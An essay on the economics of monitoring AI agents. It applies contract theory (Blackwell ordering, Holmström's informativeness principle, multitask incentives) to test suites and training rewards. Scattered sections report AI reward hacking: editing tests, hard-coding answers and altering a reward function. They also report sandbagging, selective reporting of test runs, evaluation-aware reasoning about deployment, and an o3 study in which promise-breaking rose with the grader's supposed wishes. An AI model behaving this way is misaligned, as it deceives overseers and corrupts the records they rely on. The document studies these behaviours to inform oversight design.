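# The value to developers of monitoring AI agents' outcomes when the measure can be gamed

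## What a developer pays for when it monitors an agent

In a principal–agent relationship, a principal delegates work to an agent and bears the result, as shareholders do with managers and clients do with brokers. Economists have studied this relationship since the 1970s, and the branch that asks how the principal should reward the agent is called contract theory. More recently, economists and computer scientists have applied it to artificial intelligence, where the principal is usually a developer and the agent is an AI system working with little supervision. In both settings, the principal sees some evidence of how the work went, but not the work itself. Monitoring provides better evidence, but the value of that evidence depends heavily on whether the agent can influence it.

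When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a software library, the agent's action is everything it does while working on the fix, including which files it reads, how thoroughly it checks its reasoning, and whether it repairs the cause or covers up the symptom. The outcome is whether the library now works and keeps working. The developer observes neither directly, so it runs a suite of automated tests. The test suite is the monitor, which is the procedure that produces the record, and the record is the list of passes and failures. A contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets pay, reward or permission based on the record, such as "merge any patch that passes every test" or "give the model a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure". Incentive strength, written *b*, is how much the agent's reward rises per unit of recorded performance.

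An agent with aims of its own may cut corners if the principal cannot see what it does. Economists call this incentive problem moral hazard. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes it as the agent working less hard on the principal's project than it would on its own project.

An agent's record can differ a good deal from the actual outcome even when nobody is cheating. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, measured this gap for coding agents. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed a standard benchmark's automated tests, and decided whether they would accept each one. The maintainers' judgments were noisy, since they accepted only 68 percent of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. After adjusting for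 that, METR found that roughly half of the test-passing patches would not have been merged. Some fell short only on style, but others failed to fix the bug or broke other code. A developer that counts every pass as a success can therefore miss many patches that maintainers would reject. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt with no feedback, so the result doesn't show what current agents can do.

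### The value of a record when nothing reacts to it

In a simpler problem, the patches already exist and the developer only decides which to merge. Suppose 60 percent of them are correct. Merging a correct patch gains 10, merging a faulty one loses 20, and rejecting a patch yields 0. Without any tests, merging everything yields an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 per patch, so the developer rejects everything and gets 0.

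Now suppose the developer has a test suite that passes 90 percent of correct patches and 20 percent of faulty ones. Merging the patches that pass and rejecting the rest yields 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.8 per patch. The suite is therefore worth 3.8 per patch, and the developer should pay no more than that for it. If the suite passed only 10 percent of faulty patches, the yield would be 4.6, so that upgrade is worth 0.8 per patch.

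A record has value only if it changes a decision. If a faulty merge cost 1 instead of 20, the developer would do best to merge every patch, for an average net gain of 5.6 each. The better suite would then be worth nothing, because even patches that fail it would, on average, be worth merging.

The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s when one monitor beats another for every such decision. Write P(s | θ) for the probability that a monitor produces record s when the true state is θ. Monitor A ranks above monitor B in the Blackwell order if B's record is A's record with noise added:

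P_B(s | θ) = Σ_r g(s | r) P_A(r | θ)

Here g(s | r) is the chance that the noise turns A's record r into s, and it does not depend on θ. By Blackwell's theorem, this condition holds exactly when every decision-maker, whatever its prior beliefs and payoffs, does at least as well with A as with B. The two test suites satisfy the condition because randomly turning 1.25 percent of the better suite's passes into failures and 11.25 percent of its failures into passes produces the old suite's error rates.

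Most pairs of monitors can't be ranked this way. A lenient suite might pass 99 percent of correct patches and 30 percent of faulty ones. When a faulty merge causes a loss of 20, this suite adds 3.54 per patch, less than the 4.6 added by the better suite, which is stricter. When the loss is 1, the lenient suite adds 0.22 per patch and the stricter one still adds nothing.

In this setting extra information never hurts, since the developer can always ignore it. This result assumes that the thing observed does not react to being observed. Here that means the share of correct patches stays at 60 percent, and faulty patches pass at the same rate, whatever tests the developer runs and whatever it does with the results. Unlike a geologist testing rock samples, a developer testing an agent cannot rely on this assumption.

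### The value of monitoring an agent that responds

For an agent that responds, the comparison has to allow for the response. Let U(M) be the principal's best attainable payoff with monitor M: the most it can get from any contract written on M's record, once the agent has chosen what to do under that contract. The value of monitoring is then

V = U(M_new) − U(M_old)

with the agent's behaviour worked out separately for each monitor. Running costs come off U if the monitor is not free.

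With the same numbers, the upgrade's value can differ greatly from 0.8 if the agent's behavior changes. Suppose that careless work no longer benefits the agent under the better suite, and the share of correct patches rises to 80 percent. The developer gets 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.8, so the upgrade is worth 3.0. Suppose instead that the agent learns the new tests well enough for half of its faulty patches to pass. Merging every patch that passes then yields 5.4 − 4.0 = 1.4, which is 2.4 less than the developer got with the cruder suite.

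The developer can avoid that loss if it can commit, meaning that it can stick to an announced rule even when it would later prefer another. A developer that can commit to acting only on the old tests loses nothing by having the new ones. Without that ability, better information can leave it worse off. Holmström's informativeness principle, contract theory's standard guide to which records are worth using, doesn't account for the agent's ability to influence the record.

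### Pay, training and permission

A developer can use a record to set a reward that the agent anticipates. In this classical case, the agent knows the contract, works out what it will receive and chooses accordingly, so its expectation of the record affects its choice before the record exists.

Training works differently, because the record changes the agent itself. In reinforcement learning with automatic checks, a model produces several answers to the same problem, a checker scores each, and an update makes the answers that scored above average more likely next time. The model need not anticipate anything. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what a better checker buys here. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, and let J be the rate at which correct answers pass minus the rate at which wrong ones do. Their equation for a common training algorithm is

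dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the recorded reward. If J is above zero, errors die out in the end, however noisy the checker; if it is below zero, training makes the model worse. In experiments with a small language model learning to write Python, with artificial noise in the rewards, Rad and colleagues found the turning point where the equation puts it, at J = 0.

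So a better checker speeds up training but doesn't change the error rate it ends at. The two test suites above have J = 0.7 and J = 0.8. Late in training, the error rate p falls roughly as 1/(Jt), and the other constants are the same for both suites, so switching to the better suite saves about an eighth of the training steps needed to reach a given low error rate.

That reassuring conclusion holds only if every kind of wrong answer passes less often than correct answers do. If the model finds one wrong answer that always passes, while correct answers pass nine times in ten, training favours the wrong answer. The equation also applies only if the model sometimes finds a correct answer, because this kind of training can only strengthen what the model already produces.

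Developers also use records to decide whether to release an agent, let it run code unsupervised or restrict it. This resembles the decision to merge a patch, except that the record now affects what happens to the agent itself, and there are signs that this affects how models reason. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 model during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. In one version of a question-answering test, they told the model that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. In another, they told it that a score below the threshold would. Reasoning about being under evaluation increased markedly during training, but only in the version where a high score would block deployment.

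### What stands in for a wage

In the classical theory, much of the gain from a better monitor is a lower wage bill. A human agent turns down a contract that pays less than their outside offer. If pay depends on a noisy record, a cautious agent also wants compensation for the risk of bad luck. Under limited liability, where the principal can withhold pay but cannot fine the agent, the agent may also collect an agency rent, which is a payment beyond the cost of their effort that they receive because their action is hidden. A more precise record can reduce both the compensation for risk and the rent.

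Most of this disappears when a developer trains its own model. The model has no outside offer, and its reward is just a number in the training algorithm, so a reward of 1,000 costs the developer no more than a reward of 1. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) therefore allows rewards to be free and unbounded. In some training methods, the scale of the rewards also has little effect. The algorithm that Rad and colleagues analysed, for example, divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves the update practically unchanged.

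The developer's remaining gains are better behaviour from the agent, less data and compute for a given level of performance, and fewer wrong decisions about deployment. The monitor still costs money. METR, for instance, had to pay maintainers by the hour to get a better record than the tests gave.

A customer who buys work from an AI provider is much closer to the textbook case, because the customer pays money and the provider can keep what it saves. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that charging per token (the unit of text by which providers usually charge) rewards the provider for wordiness, while a flat subscription rewards it for economising on quality. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on long-lived personal assistants, lists several recent contract models for such problems, including one for cases where the provider is tempted to substitute a cheaper model under per-token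 pricing.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report an experiment by Saig and colleagues that measures the value of closer monitoring in this setting. A provider can use any of three older OpenAI models for a task, and the customer cannot see which. The customer sees the length of the answer for free and can also pay for an inspection, in which a separate, costly model writes a reference answer for comparison. Under the best contract for getting the provider to use the strongest model, the customer inspects only short answers, pays $0.47 if a short answer compares well, and pays $0.03 for a long one without inspection. The customer's expected payoff is 14 percent higher than under the best contract based on length alone.

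This is a value of monitoring as defined above, because the calculation allows for the provider's response to each contract. But the provider can respond only by choosing a model, and each model's probability of writing a long answer is fixed. A provider that could pad its answers could easily earn the $0.03 for length.

### Whether a model pursues its reward

Applying contract theory to AI requires an account of the agent's objective. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen treat agents as maximising money, and say that this rests partly on conflating the agent with its provider. As evidence, they cite a decline in the performance of Anthropic's coding tool on complex tasks, which the tool's creator attributed to design changes that made it use less computation. Because those changes were the company's choices, the decline is only indirect evidence about a model's choices.

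When a developer trains its own model, reward is the natural substitute for money. Bergemann and colleagues offer a modest defence of talking this way. If a system's choices are coherent, an economist can represent them as if the system were maximising something, without claiming to know what goes on inside it.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was attending to rubbish at the time, so training builds habits concerned with rubbish. This does not guarantee that the robot will want the reward signal. Training selects for high reward, but it selects equally for everything that goes along with high reward, such as a clean floor, so the selection does not show that the robot will want reward. Evolution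 likewise selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that care chiefly about fitness.

Models have since become notorious for reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways their developers did not intend. In a follow-up, Turner denies that this refutes him. He argues that hard-coding the answers to a test is an unintended solution to the task, and that a system can find such a solution without valuing the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he withdraws one of his original arguments, that a model could not learn to seek reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward was. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022.

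*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards task completion, and 9 percent of the time after training on those in which the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

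Habit alone can't easily explain behaviour that moves this far with the grader's supposed wishes and against those of the leadership. But the result does not establish what Turner denied. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that uses it to protect some other aim, and their evidence of growth over training comes from a single training run. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also notes that reward hacking and reward-seeking do not always occur together. For example, a model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow learned habit, without reasoning about reward.

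The dispute affects the value of monitoring mainly through when and how the agent responds. A model that acts on what it has learned about its grader may change its behaviour as soon as it learns of a new monitor, whereas one that has only acquired habits won't change until the developer trains it on the new record, so announcing the monitor has no effect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* therefore proposes measuring each system's responsiveness to a contract. That seems right, given how much the early and late versions of o3 differed.

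### How an agent can affect its record

Distortion occurs when an agent does real work but directs it at what the developer measures instead of what the developer values. For example, a coding agent may put its effort into the functions that the tests cover and neglect readability and untested cases.

An agent can also alter the record without changing the outcome, which is called manipulation. For example, it can edit the tests or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Gameability, written *k*, is higher when an agent can do this more easily. Reward hacking covers manipulation and some forms of distortion, and it need not involve breaking a stated rule. NIST, the US standards institute, observes that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, because an unintended solution can mean that the evaluation is not measuring what the evaluator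 thinks it is.

An agent with some control over reporting can withhold results. For example, it can run the tests ten times and submit only the one clean run. The record is then misleading, even though every entry in it is genuine.

Finally, an agent can sandbag, which means performing below its ability on a test because of what a high score would lead to, such as restrictions on the model's use. Sandbagging lowers the agent's recorded scores, so a developer that checks only for inflated scores will miss it.

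## The value of better information when the record cannot be influenced

Classical contract theory mostly assumes that the agent cannot game the record. The agent chooses how hard to work, which affects what the record is likely to show, but it cannot change the monitor's error rates. This assumption makes it possible to calculate exactly what a better monitor is worth.

### A bonus for passing

A principal wants an agent to work on a task instead of shirking. Working costs the agent 1 and shirking costs it nothing. The agent is risk-neutral, so it cares only about its average pay, and it has limited liability, which rules out fines. A monitor passes honest work with probability 0.8 and shirking with probability 0.4.

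With a bonus of w for a pass, the agent expects 0.8w − 1 from working and 0.4w from shirking. It works if 0.8w − 1 ≥ 0.4w, so the smallest sufficient bonus is w = 1/(0.8 − 0.4) = 2.5. Paying for failures would only encourage shirking, because an agent that shirks fails more often. The principal therefore pays only for passes, and its expected payment is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0. Of this, 1 compensates the agent for its effort and the other 1 is agency rent.

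A better monitor passes honest work with probability 0.9 and shirking with probability 0.2. The bonus falls to 1/0.7 = 1.43 and expected pay to 1.29, so the better monitor is worth 0.71 per task to the principal. The agent works under both monitors, so the principal's gain equals the reduction in the agent's rent.

Seeing the agent's action directly would be worth a little more than the better monitor. *The value of the information in the Moral Hazard setting* (Hajjej, Hillairet and Mnif, 2023) defines the value of observing effort as the principal's payoff when it can see effort minus its payoff when it cannot. Here a principal that could see the agent working would pay exactly 1, so no monitor can improve on the old one by more than 1.0, and the better monitor achieves 71 percent of that.

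The figure of 0.71 also applies only if the principal would have paid for work under the old monitor. If work is worth 1.5 more to the principal than shirking, the principal will not pay 2.0 for it and accepts shirking instead. The better monitor lowers the required payment to 1.29, so the principal pays for work and gains 0.21. If work is worth only 1.2 more, the principal accepts shirking under either monitor, and the better monitor is worth nothing.

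Expected pay depends on the two pass rates only through their ratio. Let ℓ be the pass rate for honest work divided by the pass rate for shirking. This is the likelihood ratio of a pass, and it measures how strongly a pass suggests that the agent worked. Expected pay is then

1/(1 − 1/ℓ)

The ratio of the two probabilities of a recorded pass is 2 for the old monitor and 4.5 for the better one. If the principal runs the better monitor on a random tenth of tasks and pays only for passes on those, the probabilities fall to 0.09 and 0.02, but their ratio is still 4.5. The bonus rises to 14.29, expected pay stays at 1.29, and the principal saves nine-tenths of the cost of testing. This works only if the agent doesn't know which tasks will be tested and doesn't mind being paid in rare, large amounts.

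The agent would prefer the worse monitor, so it matters who designs it. *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a designer who chooses what the principal will see before the contract is written. It proves that the designer can bring about any division of the gains that leaves the agent at least as well off as doing nothing, and the principal at least as well off as settling for the action that takes the agent least effort. If work is worth 3 to the principal, for example, a monitor that passes all honest work and two-thirds of shirking forces the principal to pay the full 3 for it. A provider that decides which logs its customers see therefore has a reason to keep those logs coarse, even if it never falsifies one.

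Limited liability accounts for all of the 0.71. If the principal could charge the agent a fee of 1 at the start and then pay 2.5 for a pass, the principal's expected payment, net of the fee, would be 1 even with the old monitor. Harris and Raviv (1979) found more generally that a principal gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral agent's action, in a model where the agent can bear losses. A better record lowers the principal's expected payment only if the agent can't bear losses or dislikes risk.

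### The informativeness principle

The principal has to vary pay with the record to give the agent a reason to work, but an agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for that variation. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when a further signal about the agent's action eases this trade-off.

The two-action version that Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, sets out is the easiest to follow. Let f_H(x) and f_L(x) be the probabilities of record x when the agent works and when it shirks. Let s(x) be the pay for record x, and let u be the agent's utility from money, which rises more slowly as pay increases. The principal minimises its expected pay to a working agent under two constraints. Working must give the agent at least as much as its outside option, and at least as much as shirking. Give these constraints the multipliers λ and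 μ, which measure how much each one costs the principal. Setting the derivative with respect to s(x) to zero for each record gives

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

The left side rises with pay, so the best contract pays more for a record with a higher likelihood ratio f_H(x)/f_L(x). If the principal didn't need to provide incentives, μ would be zero and pay would be the same for every record, which a risk-averse agent prefers. Pay departs from that level only to the extent that the record is evidence of work or shirking. A higher score can earn less than a lower one if it mostly shows that the task was easy.

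Now add a second signal, y. The same equation holds with the joint probabilities of x and y, so pay should depend on y exactly when the likelihood ratio does. The ratio doesn't depend on y if the joint probability splits into two parts,

f(x, y | a) = g(x | a) h(y | x)

where a is the action. The second part is the same for both actions and cancels out of the ratio. This gives the informativeness principle: an additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the existing record does not.

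Holmström's proof shows why the principle holds in both directions. If y adds no information to x, the principal can take any contract that uses y and, for each x, replace the varying pay with a fixed sum that gives the agent the same average utility. The agent's incentives stay the same, and the principal pays less because the agent bears less risk. If y does add information, the principal can improve on a contract that ignores it. For some x, certain values of y are more likely when the agent has worked. The principal can raise pay by a small amount d for those values and lower it for the others, keeping a working agent's average pay the same. The incentive to work increases in proportion to d, but the cost of the extra risk increases only in proportion to d², so for a small enough d the incentive gain is larger, however noisy y is.

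A dashboard that only restates the test results adds no information, so it is worthless as a basis for pay. The same reasoning explains why insurance policies often have a fixed deductible. If care prevents accidents but doesn't affect how bad they are, the size of the damage gives no further evidence of how careful the policyholder was. The policyholder should therefore pay the same amount after any accident, and the insurer should cover the rest.

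Signals the agent cannot control can also be valuable. If a principal gives the same bug to ten other agents, their results show how hard the bug was, which helps the principal judge whether the first agent failed because it shirked. The training algorithm that Rad and colleagues analysed similarly compares answers to the same problem.

The best contract treats the record as evidence of what the agent did, but the principal already knows that the agent works under this contract, so a failure is bad luck. The principal must still withhold the bonus after a failure, because an agent that expected the bonus anyway would have no reason to work. The theory therefore assumes that the principal can commit to the contract, even without a better monitor.

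The principle has several limits:

- It gives no indication of how much a signal is worth. Holmström pointed this out himself, and the amount matters as soon as the signal costs something.
- It assumes that the principal can write any contract. With a restricted contract, such as a single pass mark, an informative signal may be of no use.
- It assumes that the agent's most tempting alternative is a slightly different level of effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that, under this assumption, only the likelihood ratio between neighbouring effort levels matters. If the agent is more tempted to skip the task altogether, a signal that detects only slight slacking may not help.
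- It assumes that the principal is risk-neutral or can base pay on the outcome itself. If neither is true, as Xie (2015), in *Information, Risk Sharing and Incentives in Agency Problems*, shows, a signal about the outcome can be worth using to share risk even if it reveals nothing about effort.

### Ranking one monitor against another

The informativeness principle compares a record with the same record plus extra information. But a developer choosing between two test suites usually has to replace one with the other, and so needs a way to rank them.

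Ranking higher in the Blackwell order is sufficient for a monitor to be at least as valuable to the principal. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, and Gjesdal (1982), in *Information and Incentives*, showed this for principals who contract with an agent. A principal with the better monitor can imitate the worse one. In the bonus example, the principal can randomly change one in seven of the better monitor's passes to failures and two in seven of its failures to passes. This reproduces the old pass rates of 0.8 and 0.4, so the old contract works as before. If the agent is risk-averse, the principal can then do better by replacing the random part of the pay with a fixed sum.

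Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, found a criterion that ranks more pairs of monitors than the Blackwell order does. It compares how spread out the bracketed term in the pay equation, 1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x), is under each monitor. This term averages zero when the agent works. Its values are 0.5 for a pass and −2 for a failure under the old monitor, and 0.78 and −7 under the better one, so they are more spread out around the same average under the better monitor. Kim proved that such a spread makes a monitor at least as good, under fairly general assumptions about the agent's utility. As Xie explains, the criterion is less demanding than Blackwell's because the principal only has to distinguish the action it wants from slightly different ones, not every action from every other.

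Even this criterion often fails to rank auditing policies, which are rules for deciding when to look more closely. According to *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis*, the likelihood ratios produced by two such policies are seldom comparable in this way, but a weaker comparison can often rank the policies if the agent's utility function has a suitable shape.

Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, takes a different approach that shows what each kind of ranking is good for. The paper represents a monitor as a matrix E, with a row for each true outcome and a column for each possible record. Each entry is the probability of that record given that outcome. A contract gives the agent some utility for each record, and these utilities form a list v. The product Ev lists the agent's expected utility from pay after each outcome. The agent's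 choice of action depends on the contract only through Ev, so one monitor is better than another if it lets the principal produce every Ev that the other does. The rewards available to the principal determine which lists v can be used.

| Order | Rewards allowed | What the higher-ranked monitor guarantees | Condition for E to rank above E′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column space | Any, including fines | It can induce every action that the other can | E′ = EG for some matrix G |
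| Conic span | Zero or more | It costs no more if the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability | E′ = EG, with no negative entries in G |
| Zonotope | Between zero and a cap | It costs no more whatever the agent's attitude to risk | Every sum of columns of E′ equals Ev for some v between 0 and 1 |
| Blackwell | Not limited to rewards | It does at least as well in every decision problem | E′ = EG, with no negative entries in G and each row of G summing to 1 |

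Each order in the table ranks every pair that the orders below it rank, and usually more. Blackwell's order is the most demanding because it covers decisions with any number of options, such as merging a patch, rejecting it or sending it back. A principal setting pay chooses only one number for each record. With two possible outcomes, the zonotope and Blackwell orders are the same.

Xia's worked example shows why the worker's attitude to risk matters. A worker can bring about the outcome the firm wants with probability a, at a cost of a², and the firm wants a to be 1. The first monitor always reports and is right 70 percent of the time. The second reports only half the time, but when it reports, it is right 80 percent of the time. If the worker is risk-neutral, the firm's expected pay is lower with the second monitor, at 2.67 against 3.5, because its favourable report has a likelihood ratio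 of 4 instead of 2.33. If the worker's utility is the square root of pay, expected pay is slightly lower with the first, at 17.5 against 17.8, because the second requires a larger and rarer bonus. A third monitor reports whenever the second does, with the same accuracy, and otherwise gives a report that is right 60 percent of the time. It lowers the same worker's expected pay to 15.5.

For a developer training its own model, the column space order may be the most relevant one. If rewards are free and unbounded, as Bergemann and colleagues allow, all that matters is which actions the developer can induce. For example, suppose a test suite passes 90 percent of correct patches, 90 percent of patches with a hidden fault and 20 percent of obviously broken ones. No reward based on these tests can favor a correct patch over one with a hidden fault. A reward can do so if the developer adds a reviewer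 who approves 55 percent of correct patches and 50 percent of those with a hidden fault. If avoiding the hidden fault takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of reward, a reward of 20 units per approval makes it worthwhile.

For a customer who pays in money, the same reviewer is almost useless, because the expected payment would be 0.55 × 20 = 11 for work that costs 1. The developer doesn't pay that, but the equation of Rad and colleagues implies that it still needs more data to learn from such a weak signal. A reward of 20 on a weak signal would also strongly tempt an agent to influence the reviewer if it could.

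All of these rankings assume that the agent's attitude to risk doesn't depend on its action. Gjesdal found that without this assumption even the Blackwell order can fail. In his example, which Xia describes, the principal has no information, and random pay makes both sides better off. Pure noise therefore has value, contrary to the informativeness principle. This can happen if working makes the agent less averse to risk, because random pay is then less unpleasant if the agent works than if it shirks.

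### How much less noise is worth

Rankings show which monitor is better but not by how much. To measure the difference, economists often use a model in which the agent's pay is a fixed sum plus b times the record, where b is the incentive strength. The record is the agent's effort, a, plus random noise with mean zero and variance s². Effort costs the agent a²/2 and is worth a to the principal.

Holmström defends linear pay for more than its simplicity, though it is not the best contract in every setting. A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target has a reason to hold sales back once the target is met or out of reach. With linear pay, one more sale always earns the same amount. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that linear pay is optimal in a model where the agent can adjust its effort as results come in.

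Let r measure the agent's aversion to risk. With normally distributed noise and a standard form of risk aversion, the agent values its pay at the average minus a charge for risk of r b² s²/2. Each extra unit of effort raises expected pay by b and costs a at the margin, so the agent chooses a = b. The fixed sum only divides the surplus, and the principal sets it so that the agent gets no more than its outside option, here zero. The principal therefore receives the whole surplus:

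b − b²/2 − r b² s²/2

The three terms are the value of the effort, its cost and the charge for risk. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = 1/(1 + r s²)

and the surplus at that incentive strength is

1/(2(1 + r s²))

The value of a less noisy monitor is the difference between two such surpluses. With r = 1, reducing the variance from 1 to 0.25 raises the surplus from 0.25 to 0.40, a gain of 0.15. About 0.09 of this comes from lower risk under the old contract. The other 0.06, more than a third of the gain, is available only if the principal also changes the contract, raising b from 0.5 to 0.8 because the lower variance makes a higher b less risky.

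Reducing the variance by one unit is worth more when the record is already fairly precise. Cutting it from 9 to 8 is worth less than 0.006, while cutting it from 1 to 0 is worth 0.25. When the record is very noisy, the principal uses such weak incentives that the agent does little, and a slight improvement in the record doesn't change the agent's behavior much.

Better information is also worth less when the agent is less responsive. If effort costs four times as much at every level, the agent raises its effort only a quarter as much for a given increase in b. Removing all the noise from a record with a variance of 1 is then worth 0.10 instead of 0.25. This is another reason to measure an AI system's responsiveness before paying for a better monitor.

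If the agent is risk-neutral, r is zero, so the best b is 1 and the surplus is 0.5 whatever the variance. Limited liability made the better monitor valuable in the bonus example, but it is absent from the linear model, where the fixed sum and the pay for a bad record can both be negative.

### Why a principal can't lose from a better record

In each of these models, the value of monitoring is zero or positive because the principal can ignore any information it doesn't want, a property called free disposal. Suppose the best contract with the old monitor gives the principal U(M_old). With the new monitor, the principal can announce the same contract and ignore everything new. The agent then faces the same choice as before and acts the same way, so the principal again gets U(M_old). The best contract with the new monitor must therefore do at least as well.

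This argument has five conditions:

- The principal can commit to ignoring the new information. If the agent expects the principal to use it later, the agent may change its behaviour from the start.
- The new record contains the old one, or the principal can reproduce the old one by adding noise. Otherwise the old contract may no longer be available.
- The agent can't influence the new record, and the new monitor doesn't make the old record easier to influence.
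- The new monitor doesn't otherwise affect the agent. For example, the agent doesn't learn anything useful from it partway through the task or dislike being watched.
- The monitor is free, or the principal subtracts its cost.

The developer in the earlier merging example, whose upgrade cost it 2.4 per patch, violated the first and third conditions.

When the conditions hold, a developer can choose between monitors by comparing each one's cost with its benefit, without worrying that better information will do harm. If the conditions fail, the Blackwell order no longer guarantees that a more informative record is better for the developer. The third condition is the hardest to meet with AI agents, since a coding agent can often access the files and the computer used to run its tests.

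### When a more precise record is worth little

A principal that can impose very large penalties may have almost nothing to gain from a better record. Holmström's lecture explains an example discovered by James Mirrlees. Let the record be effort plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, and let effort be 1 if the agent works and 0 if it shirks. A record of −4 is then about 90 times as likely from a shirker as from a worker, and lower records are even stronger evidence of shirking. The principal can pay a nearly constant wage and reserve a severe penalty for extremely low records. A working agent almost never suffers the penalty, so it bears little risk, but the threat still makes it work. By making the penalty harsher and the cutoff lower, the principal can get as close as it likes to what it would achieve by seeing effort directly. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic,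 and it requires an agent whose utility can fall without limit. But it shows that the value of a more precise record depends on what the principal can do with an imprecise one.

A small improvement to a very poor monitor may be worthless. In the bonus example, suppose work is worth 3 more to the principal than shirking. The principal will then pay for work only if expected pay is at most 3, which requires a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5. Raising the ratio from 1.1 to 1.4 has no value, because the principal still prefers not to pay for work. Babichenko and colleagues cite similar results by Radner and Stiglitz and by Singh, who found that under mild assumptions the first small amount of information has no positive marginal value. A monitoring programme may therefore be valuable to a developer even if its first small improvement is not.

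An informative record can also be redundant when another incentive already motivates the agent enough. Consider a risk-averse agent that evaluates a project and then manages it if the principal adopts it. To make the agent evaluate carefully, the principal may have to offer a large reward for the project's success. If that reward is already more than enough to make the agent manage the project well, a separate measure of the agent's management can be worthless, even though it is informative about what the agent did.

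More precise information can weaken an agent's incentive to work. In *Does Improved Information Improve Incentives?*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) study a risk-neutral agent with limited liability whose pay can't rise faster than output. The best contract then works like a stock option, in which the agent receives nothing until output reaches a threshold and then receives everything above it. Less noise reduces the agent's expected pay for a given effort, because the agent gains from good luck but doesn't bear the losses from bad luck. It also changes how likely the agent is to reach the threshold, and so whether extra effort raises the agent's expected pay.

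If the threshold is low, less noise makes the agent work harder, because bad luck is less likely to deprive it of its reward. If the threshold is high, the agent needs good luck to reach it, and less noise makes the agent work less because such luck becomes rarer. Chaigneau and colleagues show that a principal sets a high threshold relative to effort when the cost of effort rises steeply, so less noise discourages effort in the cases where getting the agent to work is hardest.

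A numerical version of the closed-form example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose effort e costs e²/2, and output is effort plus noise spread evenly between −2 and 2. The best threshold is 1.25, the agent's effort is 0.25 and the principal's expected profit is 0.125. Suppose the noise is then halved, to between −1 and 1. If the principal leaves the threshold at 1.25, output can't exceed it at the old level of effort, even with the best luck, and working harder would cost the agent more than it would gain. The agent therefore stops working, and profit falls to zero. If the principal instead lowers the threshold to 0.5, effort rises to 0.5 and profit doubles to 0.25.

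So the same improvement in precision adds 0.125 to the principal's payoff if it adjusts its contract and subtracts 0.125 if it doesn't. Chaigneau and colleagues point out that a principal that chooses its contract afresh can never lose overall, since it could always add the noise back. A developer that makes its tests more precise but keeps the old pass mark can end up worse off. In the kind of training that Rad and colleagues studied, a pass mark that none of the model's answers reach has a similar effect, because every answer gets the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from.

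## When the agent does real work aimed at what is measured

In the linear model, the agent had only one task, so it could not put effort into the wrong task. Distortion becomes possible once the agent has several tasks, such as passing the tests and keeping the code readable. The developer can then get the wrong mix of work even if every test pass is genuine.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard analysis of this problem in 1991. George Baker (1992) and Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) worked out how a measure's value depends on its fit with what the principal wants.

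### The angle between the measure and the value

Suppose the agent works on several tasks and puts effort a_i into task i. One unit of effort on task i is worth f_i to the principal and adds g_i to the record. The outcome is f·a, the sum of f_i a_i over all tasks, and the record is g·a plus noise with variance s². Effort costs the agent |a|²/2, where |a|² is the sum of the squared efforts. As before, pay is a fixed sum plus b times the record.

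A unit of effort on task i earns the agent b g_i and costs it a_i at the margin, so the agent chooses a = b g. The mix of work therefore depends only on g. Stronger incentives produce more work in the same proportions, however poor those proportions are. The surplus is

b (f·g) − b²|g|²/2 − r b² s²/2

and the best incentive strength is b = f·g/(|g|² + r s²), which gives a surplus of

(f·g)²/(2(|g|² + r s²))

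A principal that could direct the effort itself would choose a = f and get |f|²/2. Without noise, the contract achieves a share of this equal to

(f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. A perfectly precise record recovers everything if it points in the same direction as the principal's values, and nothing if it is at right angles to them.

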